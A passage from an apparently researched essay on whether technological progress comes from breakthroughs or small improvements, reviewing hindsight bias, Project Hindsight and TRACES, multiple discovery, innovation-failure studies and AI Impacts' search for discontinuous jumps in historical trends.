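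About three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had occurred. For events they believed had not occurred, 57% generally remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which was not a statistically reliable majority. The first effect appeared in 84% of students after three to six months, compared with 67% after two weeks, though that difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. According to a line fitted to the typical answers, a student who had originally given an event a 10% chance, and later believed it had happened, would remember giving it about 58%.

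One weakness of the study is that only 53% of the students who made predictions were in class for the second questionnaire, so the researchers had to post it to the others. Fischhoff and Beyth also point out that raising a probability after the event can be reasonable. If someone draws two red and two blue balls from an urn with an unknown mix of the two colours, and the fifth ball is blue, they have good reason to think blue was more likely than it had seemed. A historian who learns that the Wrights flew in 1903 may likewise conclude that the problem was easier than people thought, but it would be a mistake to believe that she, or people at the time, would have said so in 1901.

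Hindsight bias can't easily explain Wilbur Wright's confession, since he remembered thinking his own success was unlikely. But spectacularly wrong forecasts are more fun to retell, and the preference for retelling them need not cancel out hindsight bias. A reader could finish a biography believing both that the breakthrough was obvious and that nobody saw it coming.

### Counting every improvement

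Cost records avoid some of these problems because they include improvements that nobody would write a story about. In *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965), Samuel Hollander used internal records from the chemical company DuPont to explain why rayon, an artificial fibre, became cheaper to make at several of its plants from roughly 1925 to 1950. He separated the savings due to changes in technique from other savings, and sorted the technical changes into major and minor. At most of the plants, minor changes produced more than two-thirds of the savings from technical change.

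Hollander called a change "minor" if people skilled in the field would not have expected it to be difficult to develop, however much money it saved. Fischhoff's subjects found this kind of judgement hard to make once they knew the answer. If solutions look easier after somebody has found them, Hollander may have classed some difficult changes as minor, and the two-thirds figure would then be too high.

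Hollander's records also begin after the breakthrough that created the rayon industry. British chemists invented the viscose process for making rayon in the 1890s, and DuPont acquired the technology from a French company around 1920. The records therefore show how an established process gets cheaper, but not how much of rayon's progress over its whole history came from small steps.

John Enos's work on oil refining comes closer to including both stages. In *Petroleum Progress and Profits* (1962), he traced cracking, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as gasoline, from the first commercially successful process in 1913 through the later ones that replaced it, including the catalytic processes of the 1930s and 1940s. In a 1958 article from this research, he estimated savings of about 1.5% a year from the introduction of new processes and about 4.5% a year from later improvements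 to them. His record still covers only successes, because it leaves out cracking processes that never reached commercial use.

Neither study shows that the industry could have done without its major inventions. Suppose a new process cuts the cost of a product from 100 to 80, and small improvements then cut it to 40. The small improvements account for two-thirds of the total saving of 60. But if they work only on the new process, the whole 60 would have been lost without that process, and 40 would have been lost without the improvements. These losses add up to more than the total saving because 40 of it needed both. Hollander recognised this problem, and thought that minor improvements would eventually run out unless a major change made new ones possible.

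A forecaster can use the shares and the dependence for different purposes. For a five-year forecast at one refinery, the steady run of small improvements is probably the better guide. A fifty-year forecast depends more on whether another new process arrives, and a record with only a handful of new processes provides little evidence for estimating that.

Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) estimated how much more it would have cost to move American farm products in 1890 without railroads, using the best alternatives, mainly rivers, canals and wagons. The extra cost came to about 0.6% of national output for shipments between regions and at most 2.8% for shipments within them. The second figure fell below 2% if people had responded by building more canals. Fogel thought that about 5,000 miles of new canals would have kept all but 7% of the farmland in use. He concluded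 that railroads were useful but not indispensable to the country's growth.

Critics of Fogel's calculation, including the economic historian Paul David, objected that canals might have become slower and more expensive if they had carried the extra traffic, and that the calculation omits the railroads' long-term effects on where people settled and what industries they built. It also covers only farm products, which were just part of what trains carried. The railroad of 1890 already included sixty years of improvements, so even a perfect version of Fogel's figure would not separate the original invention from later work on it. Albert Fishlow came closer to separating the two in a 1966 study of railroad productivity. He found that gradual changes in the design of locomotives and freight cars, none of them famous, raised productivity more than well-known devices such as the air brake.

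These studies also use selected cases. Rayon, gasoline and railroads all succeeded on a huge scale, and each involved doing nearly the same thing millions of times, so small savings could add up. Before 1903 there was no working aeroplane, and so no cost per mile to reduce. The studies are good evidence that a famous invention can account for less of an industry's progress than its fame suggests, but weaker evidence about technologies that don't work yet, which is what Yudkowsky and Ord were writing about.

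### Multiple discovery

An essential breakthrough may not have depended on the person who made it. In early 1939 three groups independently looked for the neutrons released by fission. Szilard and Walter Zinn saw them on 3 March, in an experiment that took one afternoon once they had the equipment. Fermi's group in the same building found them with a different design, after borrowing Szilard's neutron source. Szilard wanted to keep the result secret, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had already sent a report to *Nature*, which published it on 18 March. Without Szilard, physicists would have learned about these neutrons at almost the same time.

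The sociologist Robert Merton argued that such coincidences are normal in science. In a 1961 paper he reported that he and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two independent discoverers, 51 had three, and the rest had more. Merton thought many discoveries credited to one person would also have been multiples if other researchers hadn't stopped work on hearing that somebody had got there first. Szilard's case fits this in one respect, since he could not have kept the neutrons secret for long.

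But a list of multiples can't show how common multiples are, because it leaves out discoveries made only once. Derek de Solla Price suggested a way round this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one of a thousand apples at random. On average, 368 apples would get no hand, 368 would get one, 184 would get two and 61 would get three. The ratio of twos to threes is 3 to 1, close to the 3.5 to 1 in Merton's list. If discovery works like this, 58% of discoveries (368 of 632) are made by only one person. Merton's evidence is therefore compatible with most discoveries having had a single discoverer, without whom they would have come later. The model is crude, since scientists can see which problems look ready to be solved and crowd around those.

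The legal scholar Mark Lemley reached a stronger conclusion about technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012). Drawing on surveys of hundreds of important inventions and histories of famous ones, he argued that two or more teams had independently arrived at almost all of them at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. Lemley's conclusion depends partly on how broadly one defines an invention. Many people were trying to build aircraft in 1903, but the Wrights' method of controlling theirs was unusual, so they look replaceable if the invention is "a powered aeroplane" and less so if it is "a powered aeroplane that the pilot can steer reliably".

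A replaceable inventor can still make a difference. If a rival would have produced the same thing five years later, the inventor made it available five years sooner, which could matter a great deal in wartime. For a forecaster, multiple discovery mostly weakens the lessons people draw from an inventor's character or circumstances. When several teams with different budgets and personalities make the same discovery at about the same time, what they had in common is a better guide to the timing. For the teams of spring 1939, that was the news that uranium atoms could split.

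## Studies that trace innovations backwards, and studies that include failures

Some studies of progress start with a finished technology and trace each new part back to the research behind it. In the 1960s two US government agencies paid for studies of this kind and got nearly opposite answers, each of which suited the kind of research that agency funded. The Department of Defense's Project Hindsight classed 91% of the research events behind recent weapons as technology and 9% as science. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, responded with a study called TRACES that classed about 70% of the events behind five innovations as research without a practical mission.

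### Project Hindsight

Hindsight's teams of military scientists and engineers compared 20 weapon systems and other pieces of equipment with their predecessors. The 20 included missiles, torpedoes, sea mines, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. When a new system used knowledge that the old one had not, a team asked the engineers where the knowledge came from, interviewed the people they named, and repeated this until it reached whoever had the idea. The teams called each new idea, together with the work that first tested it, an event. *Project Hindsight* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes 710 events and estimates that a more exhaustive search would have found two or three times as many.

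The project's staff tried to cover as many of the main kinds of weapon as possible, with a comparable predecessor for each where they could find one. They did not seek out systems that seemed to use a lot of new technology, and they called the sample controlled rather than random. This is a much better way to choose cases than picking famous inventions. But the list included only weapons that had reached development, and most were improved versions of something that already worked.

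The Hindsight teams found that when a new weapon was technologically similar to its predecessor, almost no single event, or small group of events, accounted for much of the improvement. A new howitzer that was light enough for a helicopter to carry, and fired about 40% further than the old one, depended on five to seven events, including a better steel and a way of welding aluminium. The improvements from the first Minuteman missile to the second depended on about 50. The Hindsight report limits its conclusion to systems of this kind. It makes an exception for the first atomic bomb, which the teams did not study, and which it supposes depended on a few very important events involving Einstein, Fermi and some other physicists. Hindsight is therefore good evidence that upgrades combine many modest advances, but it can't show how often something arrives that has no real predecessor.

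The dates of the events also provide a small test of forecasting. In at least three cases, including the Lance missile, the department began developing a system after being assured that the necessary knowledge already existed, when it did not. About 41% of the events behind Lance came after its development had started, as did 60% of those behind the second Minuteman. According to the report, engineers extrapolate from experience when they propose a system, and need new research when the extrapolation turns out to be too optimistic. Wilbur Wright, by contrast, remembered being too pessimistic. Hindsight's engineers did find the missing ideas, but a system whose engineers never found them would probably have been cancelled and so left out of the sample.

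The median cost to the department was about $60,000 for an event in science and $45,000 for one in technology. These low figures do not establish that discovery happens on a small scale, because the project's staff deliberately defined events as short activities, so that each would involve a single manager or funding policy. A ten-year programme could therefore appear in the data as a chain of inexpensive events. The medians also exclude the department's spending on research that no weapon used.

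### Where the tracing stops

If the old system had used a cruder form of a technology, Hindsight's teams traced the technology back only as far as the old system's development, which was usually after 1945. If the old system had not used it at all, they went back to about 1945, though they accepted some scientific events from as early as 1935. For some weapons, the window was shorter than the 20 years people usually cite. The Hound Dog missile was essentially complete by 1959, which left at most 14 years for most kinds of event.

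A window this short affects some kinds of research more than others. According to the Hindsight report, basic research commissioned to solve a particular problem reached weapons about nine years after its conception, while some undirected research, which scientists pursue for the sake of knowledge, took 20 years or more. The project's directors attributed two events, or 0.3% of the total, to undirected research. That figure estimates how much recent undirected research contributed directly to these weapons. Fewer than 16% of the technological events drew on science done after 1935, and the rest came from nineteenth-century theory, from trial and error, or from inventions that needed no scientific explanation. The report warns against using its findings to judge the long-term value of undirected research.

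TRACES (*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, 1968) covered a much longer period. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology traced the origins of magnetic ferrites (which stored data in early computers), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and a chemical technique called matrix isolation. Some of the events dated from the 1850s. The history of ferrites starts with crystal chemistry in 1895, passes through telephone engineering, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, and ends when computer makers first used them commercially in the early 1950s.

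| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 military systems, mostly upgrades | 5 innovations, mostly new and civilian |
| Earliest events | About 1945, or 1935 for some science | 1850s |
| Latest events | Development of the improved system | First introduction of the innovation |
| Categories | Science or technology, with science divided into directed and undirected | Nonmission research, mission-oriented research, or development |
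| Result | 9% science, including 0.3% undirected | About 70% nonmission |

The dates in TRACES allow an estimate of how much of its disagreement with Hindsight comes from the window. In TRACES, 70% of nonmission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of mission-oriented events. About 70 of every 100 events were nonmission, and a 20-year window would keep 21 of those. If the other 30 were all mission-oriented, the window would keep about 19 of them, and the nonmission share would fall from 70% to 53%. If they were all development work from the 20 years before the innovation, the window would keep all 30, and the share would fall to 41%. A shorter window would therefore have removed much of the advantage of nonmission research in TRACES, but its share would still have been far above Hindsight's 9%.

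The rest of the gap must come from the choice of cases and the labels. An innovation that is new to the world has no predecessor to build on, so its history is likely to include more of the science that made it possible. A history of the second Minuteman can leave out the earlier research on rockets. The labels also differed, because TRACES counted research as mission-oriented if it served a specific application. Developing a new material with no particular product in mind could therefore count as nonmission research in TRACES, but Hindsight would have classed it as technology. Each TRACES team also classified its own events, without detailed common rules.

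### The 2019 defence of Hindsight

Two decades may still be long enough for established technologies. In 2019 defenders of Hindsight, one of them a NASA employee, pointed out that the events it recorded became rarer beyond about five years before a system's development. They argued that if the 20-year window had cut off a large body of earlier work, events should have become more common towards the 20-year limit. They also suggested that basic science might have been important in TRACES because of the period it covered. A 50-year window ending in the 1960s includes the early development of aircraft and engines, whereas one ending in 2014 starts after governments had begun paying for research and engineering on a large scale. They expected a study of weapons with that later window to agree with Hindsight.

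The falling number of events is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the tracing rule alone would produce a fall. Hindsight's teams stopped at the predecessor whenever it had used a cruder version of the same technology. Older work is also harder to find through interviews. A decline over 20 years also doesn't rule out a second peak earlier than that. In TRACES, nonmission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation, a period that Hindsight's teams mostly did not examine. The prediction about 2014 is plausible for missiles and aircraft, but nobody has done the study that would test it.

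The defenders' stronger argument is that the two projects studied different subjects. Hindsight is more useful for forecasting the next model of an existing missile, and TRACES for explaining what made a new kind of product possible. Neither is a fair sample of innovations in general. Lane (2023), in *H – Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, calls Hindsight an attempt at objective analysis and the NSF's studies "very unscientific". TRACES did choose few cases and classify them loosely. But the Department of Defense also had an interest in the outcome, and its own staff concluded that about 95% of the knowledge in its weapons came from work it had supported directly or indirectly.

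### Counting the transistor once

Both projects reported shares of events, so every event counted equally. In Project Hindsight, the transistor counted as much as a better way of making steel. Karl Kreilkamp, a philosopher who had worked at the NSF, criticised Hindsight for this in 1971.

The Hindsight report defends equal weights using the example of the transistor. It argues that a transistor would have been of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the other components had still been large and leaky and the power had come from lead batteries. Since each advance needed the others, it concludes that all the events that contributed to a weapon had essentially equal value. The premise is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because advances that are all necessary can still differ in how hard they are to replace. Engineers who lacked one steel-making process might have found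 another within months, while engineers without transistors would have had to redesign the whole computer.

Advances also differ in how many systems use them. The report describes four groups of scientific events as especially important because so many weapons relied on them: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion, and transistors with their associated miniature components. Ignoring these differences when weighting events can greatly change the estimate of science's contribution. If each of Hindsight's science events had contributed ten times as much as a technology event, science would have accounted for half of the total instead of 9%.

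TRACES has the same weakness, so better weights could raise or lower its 70% figure. A count of events can show that an upgrade needed many separate ideas, but not whether a few of them accounted for most of the improvement, which is what someone asking about breakthroughs needs to know.

### The research behind medical advances

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps used a similar backward method in medicine in a 1976 article in *Science*. With help from physicians, they chose ten major advances in the treatment of heart and lung disease, then selected 529 key articles that had made those advances possible. They classed 62% of the articles as basic research and reported that 41% were not clinically oriented when the work was done.

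At least 21% of the articles were both basic and clinically oriented, even if all those without a clinical aim were basic research. Comroe and Dripps called research basic if it tried to explain the mechanism behind an observation, even if the researchers had a patient's disease in mind. Their 62% therefore should not be compared with Hindsight's 0.3%, which covered only undirected science. Hindsight's 9% for all science is a closer but still rough comparison.

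Starting from major advances selects on the outcome, and choosing the key articles adds a second selection. The investigators and their advisers had to decide which articles were essential to an advance when they already knew which discoveries had contributed to later advances. In 1987 Richard Smith called the study unscientific and asked for bigger and better ones.

In *From Bedside to Bench*, Grant, Green and Mason (2003) tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's method on neonatal intensive care, the treatment of very sick newborn babies. They judged the method, as originally reported, "not repeatable, reliable or valid". Supporters of basic research often cited the 62% figure, sometimes only implicitly, and British Research Councils' spending on basic research rose from £444 million in 1991/92 to £769 million in 1998/99. Grant and colleagues accept that it would be hard to blame Comroe and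 Dripps directly for this increase, but they consider the study an insufficient basis for increasing spending.

They then tried a different method. A survey of experts identified five of the most important advances in neonatal intensive care, and the investigators used publication databases to describe the research underpinning each. Of the underpinning research from about 17 years before the advances, between 2% and 21% was basic. Grant and colleagues say this method has significant limitations and warn readers not to over-interpret the result.

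Their caution is justified, because 62% and 2–21% could both be correct. Comroe and Dripps counted articles they judged essential, while the database method covered the surrounding research more broadly. If 21% of all the papers behind an advance are basic, basic papers would have to be about six times as likely as others to be essential for a list of key articles to be 62% basic, which is believable. If only 2% are basic, they would have to be about 80 times as likely, which is much harder to believe. The two studies also covered different branches of medicine and may have defined basic research differently.

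Hindsight did better on repeatability. Two teams studied the same torpedo separately, and one investigated almost 40% more events than the other. The larger list contained about 90% of the events on the smaller one, and the two gave almost the same picture of costs and funding. This agreement suggests the teams were careful, but two teams that stop tracing at the same date will both miss the science done before it.

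### Comparing successes with failures

All of these studies trace back from something that worked, so they miss research that led nowhere. Hindsight's staff argue that failure is extremely difficult to define. Their example is the Navaho missile, which never entered service but produced a great deal of technology that other projects used. They also note that disproving one idea may be as valuable as proving another. These are good reasons to label failures carefully, but researchers still need to compare successes with failures.

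Project SAPPHO supplied such a comparison for commercial products. In the early 1970s, researchers at the University of Sussex studied pairs of innovations in chemicals and scientific instruments. Both innovations in a pair were aimed at the same market, but only one had succeeded commercially. The study began with 29 pairs and was later extended to 43. The most consistent difference was that the successful innovators understood their customers' needs better.

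Pairing each successful innovation with a failed one shows whether the failures also had the features that might seem to explain success, such as a determined leader. Because both innovations in a pair faced the same market, a boom in demand cannot explain why only one succeeded.

The investigator, however, chooses the number of failures in such a sample, so it does not reflect how often projects fail. Suppose 1,000 firms each launch a product and 100 succeed, and that 80 of the successful firms and 450 of the other 900 had consulted customers. A study of 100 pairs, with the failures chosen at random, would include about 80 successful firms and 50 unsuccessful ones that had consulted customers. Among firms that consulted customers, the success rate would be 62% in the sample (80 of 130) but 15% in the full set (80 of 530). The comparison is still useful because, in both the sample and the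 full set, firms that consulted customers had four times the odds of success of those that did not. A forecaster could use the pairs to judge which of two similar projects is more promising, but would need other data to estimate the chance that either succeeds.

Matching also hides the effect of whatever the investigator matches on. Two instruments aimed at the same market at about the same time come from fields of about the same age. SAPPHO's pairs therefore can't show whether young fields produce more successes than mature ones, although such pairs could show whether small teams do better than large ones. Hindsight bias also remains a problem. Of two managers who ignored customers equally, the one whose product failed may remember ignoring them, while the one whose product succeeded may remember trusting her instincts.

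### Failures without matching successes

*Understanding Unsuccessful Innovation*, a 2021 working paper from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government statistical agency, examines only failures. It covers 19 innovations launched since 2000, including Google Glass, the Segway scooter, and Laundroid, a $16,000 laundry-folding machine. Eight of the 19 failed mainly because too few people wanted them, and six because they did not work well enough. The investigators traced 79% of the failures to mistakes during product development.

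Most of the information came from newspapers and the trade press, which give far more attention to some failures than to others. Juicero, a machine that squeezed juice packets no better than people could by hand, became notorious partly because the company had raised $120 million. A small firm whose juicer failed to sell would probably not have made the list. Ten of the 19 cases were radical innovations, but this means little because journalists may find radical products more interesting. The NCSES paper cautions that its percentages apply only to these 19 cases.

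The cases also can't show that poor market research causes failure, because they include no successes for comparison, and many successful firms may have done just as little research. The investigators ask why so many companies launch products without checking that anyone wants them, and say hindsight suggests there were ample reasons for doubt. Fischhoff's experiments give reason to distrust that impression. Whether a product counts as a failure can also depend on which users one considers. Google Glass failed with consumers, but Boeing used it to show workers how to assemble aircraft wiring.

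The case studies are still helpful for learning how things go wrong. Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys machine could sedate patients for about $150, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthetist. After opposition from anaesthetists, the company agreed to limit it to a narrow set of low-risk procedures. Hospitals still needed anaesthetists for everything else, so many saw little reason to buy the machine. The investigators classed this as a lack of demand, and a table of causes would have recorded only that, but the case study shows that the restrictions did much to reduce demand.

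### Projects that never reach launch

The NCSES investigators included a product only if its maker had launched it, because the international definition of innovation they followed excludes ideas that never leave development. The failures in SAPPHO had also got far enough to fail commercially. But firms often drop projects earlier, after a bad test or customer survey, and leaving those projects out can distort even a careful comparison of successes and failures.

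Suppose firms begin 1,000 projects and survey customers early in half of them. In each group of 500, 100 ideas are good and 400 are bad. The surveys lead firms to abandon 300 of the bad ideas, so that group launches 200 products, of which 100 succeed. The other group launches all 500, and 100 succeed. Among launched products, early surveys seem to raise the chance of success from 20% to 50%. But in both groups, 20% of the projects begun succeed. The surveys save the cost of 300 failed launches but don't produce any more successes.

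A laboratory that drops most of its ideas after small experiments may also look unusually good at large projects. To find out whether it dropped good ideas, a researcher would need to have a record of its ideas from when the laboratory first tried them, and to retest some of those it dropped.

Surveys of firms could fill a little of this gap. The US Annual Business Survey already asks companies whether they have abandoned any innovation activities. The NCSES paper proposes asking separately whether a firm stopped because it lacked money or skills, or because its own work suggested the product would fail. The answers would help show how many projects disappear before launch and why, but not how many abandoned projects would have worked.

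## Searches for sudden jumps in technological trends

Abandoned projects leave few records, but long-term measurements of a technology form a trend that shows small improvements and breakthroughs on the same scale. An investigator can use the trend to check whether a famous invention stands out from the progress around it, and may also find jumps that never became famous. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes such a search, which the group carried out between about 2015 and 2019 to help judge how likely a jump in AI is.

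### Turning a jump into years

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might contain a jump. They asked people they knew and users of Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty on their website, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. By December 2019, they had not started or had not finished investigating around fifty of them.

For each suggestion, the researchers looked for something to measure. For example, a better cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, might raise the amount a worker can clean in a day, lower the cost of cleaning it, or injure fewer people. They favoured metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and had clear data. They left out metrics that would jump for boring reasons, such as seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street around the time her household found a cheap grocer.

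They then estimated how fast the metric had been improving before each data point. They normally assumed that the trend was either a straight line or an exponential curve, and took the average rate between the two ends of whatever stretch of data seemed relevant. The size of a jump follows from that rate:

jump in years = (new value − last value) / earlier rate per year − years since the last value

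In AI Impacts' example, a quantity that had been growing by two units a year rises from 600 to 800 in five years. That rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so subtracting the five years it actually took gives a jump of 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same formula is applied to the logarithms of the values. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a century of stagnation followed by a sudden century's worth of progress scores zero.

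The project calls a jump moderate if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. A researcher also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning that the new point clearly departed from an established trend. If the earlier data are sparse or erratic, a point can lie a hundred years ahead of the best-fitting line without being very surprising, because the line itself was uncertain.

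Measuring a jump requires judgement about which years to include in the earlier rate. If a trend was flat from 1900 to 1967 and steep afterwards, including the flat years would make a jump in 1992 look much bigger. The project usually kept the old trend after one surprising point and started a new, faster one after two in a row.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more. All the jumps came from 63 events, ten of which produced a robust jump of over a century. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained such a jump.

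The ten events were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, and a ceramic that carries electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than earlier superconductors did.

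Nuclear weapons produced the biggest of the modern jumps. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. This rating had risen from around 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, and in 1945 it reached about 4,500, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But the researchers found no clear sign that early nuclear weapons improved explosive power per dollar, though they consider that evidence weak.

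The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but how far it was ahead of its time depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) puts it around 400 years ahead, assuming linear or exponential growth and using the Royal Navy's largest warships in place of a missing record of large ships in general. The warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates until it reaches infinity on a particular date, in this case in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Even a much larger ship could hardly have been much earlier, because the curve allowed ships of any size about a decade later. No real trend could have continued like that, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

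No discovery made the *Great Eastern* possible at that moment. As far as Grace can tell, it existed because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be a good idea. It never filled its cargo holds, and its owners eventually sold it to lay cable. A list of jumps therefore includes some events that were hardly research breakthroughs. It also leaves out some of the most famous inventions, at least on the metrics that AI Impacts tried:

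| Invention | Metric | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive power for the money | None clear |
| Eli Whitney's cotton gin | Cotton cleaned per person per day | 10 to 25 years, not robust |
| Penicillin | US deaths from syphilis | Under 10 years |
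| AlexNet | Errors in labelling images | Under 10 years |

AlexNet, one of the two breakthroughs that Sutskever cited, was a few years ahead of a trend based on only two years of competition results. Penicillin arrived when deaths from syphilis were already falling quickly, and it doesn't seem to have been much more effective than the previous drug in patients who completed treatment. Its main advantage was being far less unpleasant to take. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, look like jumps of over a thousand years each, but the researchers suspect that they are missing records of earlier machines.

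Some jumps came from steady progress that had to pass a threshold before it counted. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liners of 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aircraft couldn't cross until 1919, and by then their speed had been growing for sixteen years without affecting the record for the fastest crossing. Grace thinks somebody watching rocket speeds in the 1950s could have foreseen the similar jump from intercontinental missiles. A forecaster who looked only at the crossing record would have had no warning of either jump.

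### How much of the progress came in jumps

AI Impacts also found that robust jumps of over a century supplied an average of 14% of total progress across the 38 trends, and 38% in the trends that had at least one. So even among technologies chosen because they might contain jumps, most progress came in smaller or less clear-cut steps.

But a jump may also start a period of faster progress, which is counted in these percentages as later improvement. Fifteen of the trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year until around the discovery of the new ceramic in 1987, when the rate became 5.7 degrees a year. Grace describes the link between jumps and changes in rate as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, the 14% understates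 how much progress would have been lost without the jumps, just as counting small savings in a rayon plant understates the importance of the process they depended on.

### The 32% as an upper bound

AI Impacts describes the 32% as at best a loose upper bound for similar trends, because the researchers went looking for jumps. How loose it is depends on how well people can guess where the jumps are; if those who sent in suggestions had guessed at random, their choices would have introduced no bias. Grace's impression is that whether an innovation sounds like a big deal is somewhat, but not closely, related to whether it produced a jump. She also came to think that jumps were more common than she had expected, partly because the team kept finding them where it wasn't looking for them. Both observations suggest that the researchers selected for jumps less effectively than they intended, and that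 32% may be closer to the ordinary rate than "loose upper bound" implies.

Missing data has the opposite effect and hides some jumps. Measuring a jump requires at least two earlier data points, and the team examined some trends over only a short period. A poorly recorded jump in 1650, for example, would not appear. In a collection like this, the bias from choosing promising trends is probably larger than the bias from missing data, but nobody has measured either.

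The percentage also depends on what counts as one case. Four of the ten events come from three closely related trends, the speeds at which passengers, messages and weapons could cross the Atlantic. If each case is an area of technology instead of a trend, 9 of the 21 (43%) had a robust jump of over a century. A researcher could raise or lower either figure by adding similar metrics, such as explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to set off the bomb. Grace would like a more random sample.

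### Fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to get closer to a random sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, which other people had made for another purpose. The technologies ranged from aviation and the transistor to condoms, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had included a jump. He decided that 19 had one, 13 might have, and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the jumps "big", which gave him an initial estimate that 24% of technologies had a big jump.

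To compare this with the 32%, Sempere guessed that a third of his 12 big jumps would prove robust and over a century in size if somebody investigated them properly. That gives 4 technologies out of 50, or 8%. This is an estimate that depends on both his judgement about the 12 jumps and the fraction he guessed.

One of the project's researchers replied that the two percentages describe different stages of a search. People start with all technologies, pick out those that might contain a jump, check which deserve a closer look, then collect data and measure. The 32% is the share of cases that passed once they reached the measuring stage. Sempere's 24% is closer to the share of all technologies that would get that far. Multiplying the two gives about 8%, which is why his guess of a third produced such a similar result.

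Sempere could also do a limited check of his guess of a third, because the project had investigated eight technologies from his list. He had marked seven of them as probable big jumps, and the project had found robust jumps of over a century in three of those seven, or 43%. Using 43% instead of a third would raise his final estimate from 8% to about 10%. But with only seven cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 80%, so Sempere reasonably took the check only as a sign that he was in the right range.

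Both estimates rely on subjective decisions. Sempere did all the coding himself and suspected that someone interested in jumps would see too many of them. He suggested pooling several people's assessments, as other forecasters had done when grading old predictions. The 38 trends are based on numerical data, but deciding which jumps were robust was also a personal judgement. Grace expects that corrections could change one or two of the ten events and would be surprised if they added or removed more than three.

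The two approaches give different results for the printing press. Sempere counts it as a big jump. The AI Impacts team measured a jump in book production around that time but did not call it robust, because the data came at intervals of 50 or 100 years and nearby centuries had jumps almost as large. Book prices also fell sharply, but they seem to have fallen by a similar amount not long before, when paper replaced parchment. Sempere objected that requiring robustness excludes jumps that probably happened but left poor data. This objection is fair, since poor records are not evidence of smooth progress. But his own method has no trend to measure against, so he may be counting the press as a jump because it was important.

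Broad categories may inflate Sempere's 24% figure for big jumps. Robotics, for example, contains dozens of technologies, so at least one of them has probably jumped even if jumps are rare. When the project's researcher raised this, Sempere divided his list into 21 broad technologies and 29 narrower ones. Big jumps were equally common in both groups, at 24%, but medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad group (29% compared with 10%). The equal rates of big jumps are only weak evidence that breadth didn't matter, because five cases out of 21 and seven out of 29 are too few to rule out a difference of 20 percentage points. Sempere also decided which technologies were broad partly by intuition, knowing which ones he had marked as jumps.

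The list is biased towards technologies that lasted and changed a great deal, because people tend to write histories of those, even though its editors weren't looking for jumps. It includes perpetual motion machines, but most ideas that failed in a workshop have no history on Wikipedia, and including them would lower the share of technologies with a jump. The list may also favour inventions known in English-speaking countries. It covers very different periods too. Printing in 1450 is the earliest jump in Sempere's data, and the next is petroleum in 1850, so a single percentage for all of history is a poor guide to how often jumps happen now. Estimating the yearly chance of a jump requires further assumptions about when each technology began.

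### Algorithms for 113 problems

Another way to avoid selecting successes is to start from problems and measure how much better people got at solving them. In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote, with evidence from a single kind of problem, that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson checked the claim in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 algorithm families, each a set of methods for one problem, such as sorting a list.

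Around half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough for people to use them in completely new ways. For problems of moderate size, 30% to 43% of families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware, so the council's example was real but not typical.

This survey includes the stagnant cases that a history of great algorithms would omit, because a problem stays in a textbook whether or not anyone has found a faster solution. It still leaves out problems that nobody thought worth teaching. It also measures theoretical efficiency, usually in the worst case, and the gain on ordinary data may be different.

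The size of an algorithm's improvement often depends on the size of the problem. Suppose an old method for handling n items takes n² steps and a new one takes n × log₂ n. With a thousand items, the new method needs about a hundredth as many steps. With a million, it needs about one fifty-thousandth. The same discovery would look like a modest improvement to people with small problems and a huge jump to people with large ones. Gundlach, Thompson and colleagues later examined the same kind of dependence in AI training in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

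### Poor first versions

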